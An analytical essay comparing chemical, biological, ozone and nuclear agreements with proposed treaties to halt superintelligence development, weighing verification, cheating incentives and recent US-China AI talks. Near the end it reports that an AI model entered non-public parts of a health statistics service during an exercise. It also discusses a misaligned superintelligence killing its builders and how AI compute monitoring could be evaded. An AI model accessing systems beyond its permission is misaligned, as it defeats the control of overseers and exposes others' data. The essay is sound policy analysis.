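American chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, so they helped write the inspection rules. Their main trade association, which represented more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic chemicals, held seven trial inspections at members' plants. The US government ran its own trial at a private plant in 1989, and other countries followed. The resulting rules let a company shield equipment and information during a challenge inspection if they were unrelated to chemical weapons.

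The treaty also placed a light burden on industry. The White House expected it to affect about 2,000 American companies, according to a fact sheet from the ratification campaign reproduced in FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Some 1,800 of them would only have to tick a box about the range of chemicals they made, and about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. Staying out would have cost the industry more, because the CWC restricts trade with non-members. The industry could have lost $500–600 million a year in business if the Senate had refused to ratify, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. The White House had reason to play down the burden because it was trying to win votes, but the industry's support was real. ICCA, the international association of chemical producers, says the global industry gave the convention its "full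 and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations.

AI companies could run similar trials in their data centres now, before any treaty, but they would have less reason than chemical companies to welcome the result. Chemical companies did not depend on selling nerve gas, so the ban mostly meant extra paperwork for them. The MIRI draft agreement would stop AI companies from training larger models, which is central to their business. AI 2040: Plan A is closer to the bargain the chemical industry accepted, because companies would keep developing and selling AI under supervision, although they would also have to publish their algorithms.

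### How much the chemical ban covered

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which together have about 98 percent of the world's population. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not members in 2023. North Korea matters most because other governments believe it has a large stockpile of chemical weapons.

Eight members declared chemical weapons, according to India's National Authority CWC, the office that carries out the treaty in India. Members also declared 97 factories that had made such weapons, and Scher and colleagues say most of these have been verifiably destroyed. OPCW (2023) announced that the United States had destroyed the last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

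The CWC gave members ten years, until April 2007, to destroy their chemical weapons. No country met the original deadline, according to the encyclopedia article *Chemical Weapons Convention*, though several met later deadlines approved by the OPCW. The United States finished 16 years late. The delay did little harm to the ban because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were and could check that nobody had removed them. An AI agreement could survive some similar delays, such as a country being slow to move inspected chips into a shared facility. A delay in stopping a large training run would put the agreement in more danger.

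The 72,304 tonnes include only what governments declared. The OPCW could confirm that all of it had been destroyed without knowing how much governments had not declared.

### Syria joined within a month and hid weapons for years

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the CWC and give up its weapons to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It deposited its accession papers in mid-September, less than a month after the attack. By 16 October, the UN and the OPCW had set up a joint mission to eliminate the programme by the middle of 2014. The mission closed in September 2014, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that Syria had destroyed everything it had declared.

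Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team identified those responsible for six attacks, but the Security Council could not agree to extend the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017. OPCW members then gave their own inspectorate the power to name those responsible. In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. Russia continued to protect Syria in the Security Council. In 2024 the UK government's *The whole Council must oppose the use of chemical weapons* counted 19 unresolved issues with Syria's declaration, despite about 150 technical meetings.

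Inspectors made more progress after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported traces of nerve agent at one site and information about more than 100 other places that might have been part of the programme. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors had since verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. In October the new government said it had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to Jeles's report for the Syrian state news agency, *Syria submits 100,000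 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026).

Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria was hiding something, but they found this cache almost 13 years after Syria joined the CWC, and only because a new government helped them. The CWC was still worth having, because Syria could not later use the chemicals it gave up in 2014. A treaty against superintelligence would have no such partial benefit if one member secretly built it.

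Syria's accession also shows how quickly a government can sign when a stronger one is threatening to bomb it. The United States and China together could put that kind of pressure on most countries, but nobody could easily put it on either of them. The Assad government's later conduct also suggests that a country that joins out of fear will hide what it can.

### Russia and the use of chemicals in Ukraine

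Russia also completed the destruction of its declared stockpile. Walker nevertheless accuses it of using novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists invented, in attempts to assassinate a former spy and an opposition leader. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions. Russia lost its bid for re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council.

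Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW initially considered the evidence from Ukraine "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open a formal investigation. In November 2024, the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. It did not determine who had used the gas. Even when inspectors identify a chemical with great confidence, governments may still dispute who was responsible, and the same problem might arise if inspectors found an illegal AI model on a rented server.

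If the British and American accusations against Russia are correct, two of the eight countries that declared stockpiles later used chemical weapons as members of the CWC. If each country able to build superintelligence had the same one-in-four chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that *n* such countries all complied would be 0.75ⁿ, or 56 percent for two countries and 24 percent for five. Eight countries are too few for a reliable estimate, and a government that cheated on an AI treaty might fail or be caught before it finished. Even so, these odds would be alarming for an agreement that cannot survive one successful violation, and they get worse as more countries acquire enough chips.

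### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1968, negotiators in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but they soon separated the two. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The process took less than seven years, about a quarter of the time the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took. By 2024 the BWC had 187 members.

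Negotiators saved time by leaving out inspections. The BWC has no inspectorate, and its support office has three full-time staff. Since 1987 members have agreed to report each year on matters such as laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks, but nobody is assigned to check the reports. These gaps explain the BWC's low score in the Uppsala comparison.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature, it set up a secret biological weapons programme called Biopreparat, which eventually employed more than 50,000 people. They produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some biological agents for intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists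 defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Biopreparat had about ten times as many employees as the leading AI companies have technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, yet it stayed hidden for 16 years. This weakens the common argument that a secret AI project would involve too many people to stay secret. A project that needed a very large data centre would be easier to spot, but research into more efficient algorithms would be more like the work in Biopreparat's laboratories, which looked lawful from outside. The defections support the MIRI draft agreement's offer of asylum to whistleblowers, although a warning after 16 years would come far too late.

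### Why the 2001 protocol failed

In 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) asked a group of experts to study how inspections might work. A draft protocol was ready ten years later, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Many ordinary laboratories and breweries have equipment that can grow dangerous bacteria, and a few vials are enough to start a large batch, so inspectors cannot rely on counting tonnes as they do with chemicals.

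American drug companies, by contrast, lobbied against the protocol because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Their trade association supported the CWC in the same decade, so they were not against inspectors in general. A chemical inspector can look for a few listed substances and ignore the rest of the plant, but in a biotechnology laboratory, the microbes an inspector would want to examine may be the company's most valuable secret.

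AI resembles biology in this respect, since an inspector might need to see a company's code and data to know what it was training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting only the largest groups of chips, and checking a random selection for tampering with their monitoring equipment. That would protect secrets and keep the number of inspections manageable, but it would leave many smaller sites undeclared, which was Mahley's complaint. The MIRI draft agreement instead requires countries to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so far more companies would have a reason to lobby against it.

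The American rejection left the BWC with no inspections, although even weak ones might have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to hide. Mahley's objection would be stronger against an AI treaty, because one undeclared site could defeat the treaty. Partial inspections would still be useful if they forced a cheating government to work with fewer chips and gave other governments more time to detect the violation.

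## Why was the ozone agreement quick and nearly universal, and does AI resemble it?

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it relies mainly on what governments report about themselves, but it has worked far better. By 2009 every state had joined and members had phased out 97 percent of the controlled chemicals, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). Scher cites the protocol as a precedent for a treaty on superintelligence, but how much the precedent helps depends on why the protocol worked.

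### Nine months or fifteen years

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were reaching the upper atmosphere intact and then releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

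International talks began in 1981 and moved slowly. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent. The chief American negotiator recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

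Negotiations on limits became serious in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze both for three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. Participation became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified. In UNEP's *Decision XXI/1* (2009), the members noted that no treaty in history had more parties.

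| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina's warning, 1974 | Protocol in force, January 1989 | 14 to 15 years |
| First talks on an agreement, 1981 | Protocol adopted, September 1987 | About 6 years |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Protocol adopted, September 1987 | 2½ years |
| Serious negotiations, December 1986 | Protocol adopted, September 1987 | 9 months |
| Protocol adopted, September 1987 | Protocol in force, January 1989 | 15½ months |
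| Protocol in force, January 1989 | Universal participation, September 2009 | 20 years 8 months |
| Protocol adopted, September 1987 | CFC phase-out due in every country, 2010 | About 22 years |

Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but those months followed more than a decade of research, national bans and inconclusive talks.

Governments also acted before scientists had proved that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. An international panel did not confirm that CFCs were to blame until March 1988. This is probably the most encouraging part for advocates of an AI treaty, who are also asking governments to act against a danger that nobody has yet observed. But politicians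 in 1987 could point to the Antarctic hole and to skin cancer, which voters already feared.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests copying the two stages of Vienna and Montreal, but imposing limits on training from the start because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. A new organisation would then have five years to propose the conditions for relaxing those limits. The change is sensible, but the Vienna Convention was easy to accept because it required so little of the countries that signed, and immediate limits would remove that advantage.

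### Few producers, and alternatives within reach

A few rich economies used most of the CFCs. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 1986 consumption for 20 countries and regions, and the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for 85 percent of that total. A handful of chemical companies, including DuPont in the United States and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, dominated production. AI resembles ozone in this respect, since very few companies make advanced chips and a few American firms own most of those chips.

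The small number of producers made the rules easier to enforce, but it also gave each producer more influence. European companies opposed cuts, and their executives often served on official delegations. Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

American companies were more flexible because the 1978 aerosol ban had already pushed them to look for alternatives. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 producers and users accepted international controls. A month later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said that alternatives could be sold in volume within five years, given the right incentives. CFCs were not especially profitable, and Sunstein thinks in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American companies probably expected to do better than their foreign competitors in the market for replacements.

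Substitutes for CFCs were within reach in 1987, but many were not yet on sale. Benedick says the protocol's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. Once companies knew the CFC market would shrink, they had a reason to invest in alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a chemical derived from citrus fruit. The phase-out was faster and cheaper than industry had predicted.

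AI companies have more to lose from a treaty than CFC producers did. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock, which was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. This exaggerates the gap because it compares a market's size with a company's share value, but the gap is still large. American companies sold a little more than $500 million of CFCs a year. They could also give up CFCs and remain chemical companies, whereas several AI companies exist largely to build the systems that a treaty would forbid.

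### The American calculation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that complying with the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits at $3,575 billion if other countries joined and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. By these estimates, even acting alone was worth about 65 times its cost. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the agency expected to kill over five million more Americans by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs.

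Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had no incentive to cheat. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 without controls. American action alone would reduce that loss only to 49 percent, while the protocol would hold it to 1.2 percent.

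Sunstein contrasts the ozone agreement with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. American officials thought Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, even if every party complied, and the United States refused to ratify it. Given current perceptions of AI, a treaty on it looks more like Kyoto. The United States leads in AI, and its leaders expect large economic and military gains from continuing to develop it, so they would see a halt as a large loss.

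If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably destroy the country that built it, they might see restraint as being in their own country's interest, as it was with ozone. Scher contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals. He says a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else.

Whether a country should then stop alone depends on how much its own project adds to the danger. In the payoff table near the start, racing is always the better response to a rival that races, because a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If a second racer instead raises the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 20 percent, a state whose rival is racing can expect 0.4 − 0.2C if it races and −0.15C if it pauses, so pausing is better when C is greater than 8. That threshold is much higher than the 2.3 at which mutual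 pausing becomes stable. With CFCs the threshold was low, because every tonne that the United States did not release reduced the harm to Americans.

The 1978 aerosol ban is a partial precedent for Kokotajlo's revised proposal, in which the United States regulates its own AI companies before asking China to match the rules. The ban encouraged American companies to innovate and left them with less to lose from a treaty, but it allowed Europe to overtake the United States as the leading source of CFC emissions. Unlike that change, losing the lead in AI might threaten American security.

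### Trade bans

The protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them starting in January 1993. A list that took effect in May 1992 extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that could show they were obeying the rules were exempt.

The threat of a ban on goods made with CFCs probably helped persuade South Korea to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The country could probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs, as its production rose from 36 percent of what it used in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the protocol allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them. Members could hardly have enforced a ban on goods made with CFCs, and in 1993 experts advised against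 one because finding traces of CFCs in such goods would be very expensive or impossible.

The OECD notes that South Korea had other reasons to join, including technical help and public concern about ozone. It adds that the trade bans became more powerful as membership grew, because each new member shrank the market outside the agreement.

An AI coalition could put even more pressure on other countries than the ozone agreement's trade bans did. South Korea could make its own CFCs, but almost no country could make advanced AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply the equipment. However, this pressure works best on countries that are behind. The trade bans succeeded because the largest markets were already in the agreement, and nobody could have used the bans to force the United States to join. The hardest negotiation over an AI treaty would come before its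 members had any such markets to withhold.

### Money and extra time

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the negotiations, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." But China and India together had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and many of their citizens would soon be able to afford refrigerators.

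The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but apart from Mexico very few of them joined before 1990. That year, members agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. It received $240 million for 1991–93, including $80 million for the accession of China and India, and another $1.05 billion for the following six years. Developing and developed countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it. Membership then grew rapidly.

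The delay let China's consumption of CFCs and halons almost double between 1986 and 1994, while the European Union's fell by 88 percent. Legal production for developing countries also made smuggling easier to hide, and illegal trade reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. The ozone layer could withstand this because total use was still falling.

An AI treaty could copy the ozone agreement's fund more easily than its ten-year delay for developing countries. Rich members could quite cheaply pay for supervised data centres in poorer countries or share the benefits of AI with them. China would be harder to compensate. The ozone fund covered the cost of replacing known equipment, but nobody can calculate what a country would lose by giving up a chance to build superintelligence first. A ten-year exemption for any country with enough chips to build it would defeat the treaty's purpose.

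### Tightening the controls

Members can tighten the timetable for any chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds all of them six months later. The rules allow a majority vote, but in practice members decide by consensus. The original protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to the end of 1995. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists advised members on what was necessary and feasible.

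Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997, only 72 of the protocol's 163 members had ratified the 1992 amendment. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014), the last member ratified the 1999 amendment in December 2014.

An AI treaty would need something like the faster procedure, since its compute thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improved. Six months might still be too slow, because it is about as long as the American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. Political agreement could be a bigger problem. Ozone controls tightened quickly partly because the main opponents had changed sides. By 1990 ICI saw a profitable market in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. AI companies would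 have no similar reason to welcome a lower threshold.

Members were also patient with countries that missed their targets. When Russia failed to comply in 1996, they recommended international assistance for phasing out the chemicals. This patience made sense because most violations came from poverty or disorganisation. It would be dangerous with a country that was secretly training a superintelligence.

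### How the air exposed illegal production

The protocol's most serious known test began around 2012 and involved CFC-11, a chemical once widely used to make insulating foam. Natural processes remove about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year (Associated Press, 2018), while old products continue to leak some. Scientists can therefore estimate emissions from changes in its concentration, without relying on government reports.

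Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been. Their calculations implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

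Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and these spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled. They could not locate the rest of the rise because many parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

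Shandong and Hebei were also the provinces whose officials had under-reported other air pollution, so China's own records would have been unreliable. The foreign stations could detect the emissions without those records or permission to enter a factory. Journalists and environmental investigators also reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level, and the episode seems not to have substantially delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

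The monitoring depended on work governments had begun long before they needed it. The Vienna Convention limited no chemicals, but it still supports scientists who measure the atmosphere, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. Governments that are not ready to limit AI could similarly fund work now on detecting large training runs.

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would probably have no evidence as good as the air measurements that reveal CFC emissions. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. A better algorithm leaves no physical trace, and a spy can copy a finished model without disturbing the original. Detection could also come too late. Even with air measurements, about five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first paper to report it, and researchers took another year to trace much of it to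 eastern China. On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less time than that.

### Could limited AI be the substitute?

Advocates of an AI treaty could argue that the world already has a substitute for superintelligence in useful but limited AI. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and would accept any chemical that provided them. Most people who use AI want help with code, translation or medical questions, and existing systems can provide much of it. The MIRI draft agreement would let companies keep running these systems, and Finke expects AI at least as powerful as today's to remain in use.

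The substitute would not have to be perfectly safe. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, though a tonne of HCFCs does at most 11 percent as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11. The protocol permitted HCFCs for decades while companies developed better options. Limited AI could be a similar compromise. A firm cap on training might push AI companies to make permitted systems safer and more useful, as the protocol pushed chemical companies to improve refrigerants.

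This argument is good for ordinary customers but weaker for the companies and governments leading the AI race. A refrigerator with a new coolant did the same job as the old one, whereas superintelligence attracts investment because it might do things that limited AI cannot. DuPont could hope to lead the market for substitutes, but a cap on training would let competitors catch up with the leading AI companies and make it harder for those companies to charge high prices. Governments may also fear that a rival with superintelligence would dominate them, a fear they did not have about refrigerators.

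Suppose that limited AI, the substitute, adds 0.5 to each state's payoff in the table unless a catastrophe destroys it. A state whose rival pauses then prefers to pause once C is above about 1.8, instead of 2.3, because it has more to lose. But if the rival is racing, the state is equally likely to keep that benefit whether it races or pauses, so the benefit gives it no reason to stop. Limited AI could therefore make a mutual pause easier to sustain, but the two governments would first have to convince each other that they had stopped.

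## How does the assumed pace compare with the fastest agreements on record?

The ozone talks lasted nine months or about six years, depending on the starting point. To compare agreements fairly, the table measures each one from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks. It counts membership as near-universal once about nine in ten states have joined. The last three rows give the times that the plans assume. The table omits MAIM because MAIM has no text for governments to sign.

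| Agreement or plan | Proposal to signature | Signature to force | Force to near-universal membership | Force to completion of the main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 years | 20 months | 25 years (178 members) | Disarmament unfinished after 56 years |
| INF Treaty | 6 years | 6 months | Two parties only | 3 years |
| START I | 9 years | 3 years 4 months | Not sought | 7 years |
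| New START | 1 year | 10 months | Two parties only | 7 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 years 8 months | 3 years | About 41 years (178 members) | Never verified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24½ years | 4 years 3 months | 10 years (182 members) | 26 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 6 years | 15½ months | 20 years 8 months (every state) | 21 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans at once, treaty later | No fixed time | No fixed time | Hold for 20 years |
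| MIRI draft agreement | No fixed time | No fixed time | At least as many members as the NPT, no date | 120 days to find and consolidate the chips |
| AI 2040: Plan A | About a year, ending in 2029 | Almost none | Not needed at the start | 1 to 3 years to working inspections, 11 years in all |

The seven past agreements took a median of six years from proposal to signature and 20 months from signature to entry into force. The median for the whole process was about seven and a half years. At that pace, a treaty first proposed in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2034, five years after the deal in Plan A.

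Only New START was as quick as Plan A assumes. Its negotiators had a deadline because START I was about to expire. They could also simplify START I's definitions and inspection routines, which the two militaries had used for 15 years, instead of inventing new ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have no such earlier treaty to adapt.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had trouble reaching each other. American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. To save time, he used Moscow radio to announce his final acceptance of a settlement.

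On 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a direct communications link. The link was working by 30 August. The agreement specified the teleprinters, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Neither country's legislature had to ratify the agreement.

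The hotline was quick to arrange because neither government gave anything up. It limited no weapons, so there was nothing to inspect and no advantage in cheating. Even so, it was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading for a damaged American ship were on a rescue mission.

### The test ban of 1963

The ban on most nuclear tests was quicker still, if only its final months are counted. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a treaty ten days later. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the Moscow talks opened.

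But the three governments had been negotiating in Geneva since October 1958. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which the seismometers of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites and had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

The negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the ban, so they no longer needed inspectors. Each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory by the radioactive debris. The negotiators could also work from the draft of a limited ban that Britain and the United States had presented in August 1962.

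Negotiators reached the 1963 treaty quickly by limiting its scope, which left underground tests legal. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of the later ones underground. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Governments did not finish a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. However, the 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and its original members have largely kept to it for 63 years.

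An AI deal on this model would cover what governments can already see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, but not what happens inside them. In 1963 the gap was tolerable because a bomb exploded deep underground did little direct harm, but a similar gap in an AI deal would leave out the training runs that might produce a superintelligence.

### Would a superintelligence deal look like a treaty at all?

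Some people who work on AI verification think that treaties are the wrong comparison. They expect governments to do little about superintelligence until events frighten a president, who will then have days or weeks to act. A small group would decide with poor information, as President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers did over thirteen days in October 1962. They would strike a crude deal with China and check it with whatever they already had, such as spies, satellites and export records. That deal would buy time to build something better, with much more money and talent available once leaders were afraid. On this view, having a few usable tools ready on the first day matters more than a perfect treaty text.

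In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach a settlement that quickly. Khrushchev promised to remove his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and, in secret, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev also accepted United Nations inspections in Cuba, but the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, refused to let the inspectors in, so American ships and aircraft checked the withdrawal by photographing missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters.

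That worked for large missiles. But American officials did not know that the Soviet Union also had about 100 smaller nuclear weapons on the island, which stayed there until December. A crisis deal on AI could run into the same two problems, because a third country might refuse to let inspectors into the data centres it hosts, and a government might not disclose chips that nobody else knew it had.

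Presidents can exchange promises even faster when they don't insist on checking them. On 27 September 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Both governments feared that somebody might lose control of the weapons, a fear similar to the one that would drive an AI deal. They then removed thousands of weapons from service, but neither could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its own.

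AI companies have already made promises of this kind. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had slowed its own development. The two announcements came within a month, without a treaty or inspectors.

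Iran is probably the best precedent for a crude deal followed by a better one. In November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed to freeze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme. The freeze began eight weeks later and held while negotiators spent 20 months on the full agreement. But the IAEA had been inspecting Iran for decades and could check the freeze by visiting known enrichment plants more often, whereas no equivalent agency has inspectors in American or Chinese data centres.

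### What cannot be done in days

Building an inspectorate from nothing takes longer, even when both governments want it. President Reagan set up an agency for INF Treaty inspections in January 1988, a month after signing. Its teams made their first visits in July and had checked more than 100 Soviet sites by the end of August. That speed makes the MIRI draft agreement's 120 days seem less unrealistic than the rest of the table does. But the Soviet government had given the United States a list of its missiles and their locations when it signed. Under the MIRI draft agreement, most governments would first have to find out what they had.

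Declarations from private industry can take much longer. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had 30 days to make their first declarations, and many missed the deadline. The United States joined in 1997. In October 1998, Congress passed the law that required companies to report, and the government submitted its industry declarations in 2000.

These delays matter because the United States is thought to have only a short lead. If it paused on trust while China secretly carried on, and inspectors took seven and a half months to finish their first round, as they did in 1988, China could already have used up a six-month lead. Governments could shorten the wait to weeks by recruiting inspectors, agreeing on procedures and listing their large data centres beforehand. The crisis argument is therefore right about preparation, but it understates how much of the work is diplomatic. The United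 States can build monitoring equipment alone, but it needs China's permission to practise using it in a Chinese data centre.

The pace also depends on what governments pledge first. Satellites can detect the heat from a working data centre, so governments could check a promise to switch off whole sites almost at once. They would be reluctant to make that promise because it would also cut off millions of customers. A promise to stop training but keep serving customers would be much less disruptive, but satellites could not check it.

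### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place four months later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the regular trade consultations, where the two sides also bargain over tariffs.

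Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", even though his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. At the summit, the governments committed to continuing their dialogue on AI and setting up a communication channel for incidents. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

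The incident channel is the closest AI equivalent to a hotline, but the US and Chinese governments have said much less about it than the United States and Soviet Union said about their 1963 teleprinter link. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. OpenAI had disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar event. The 1963 hotline needed no such definitions because the leaders could use it for anything they liked.

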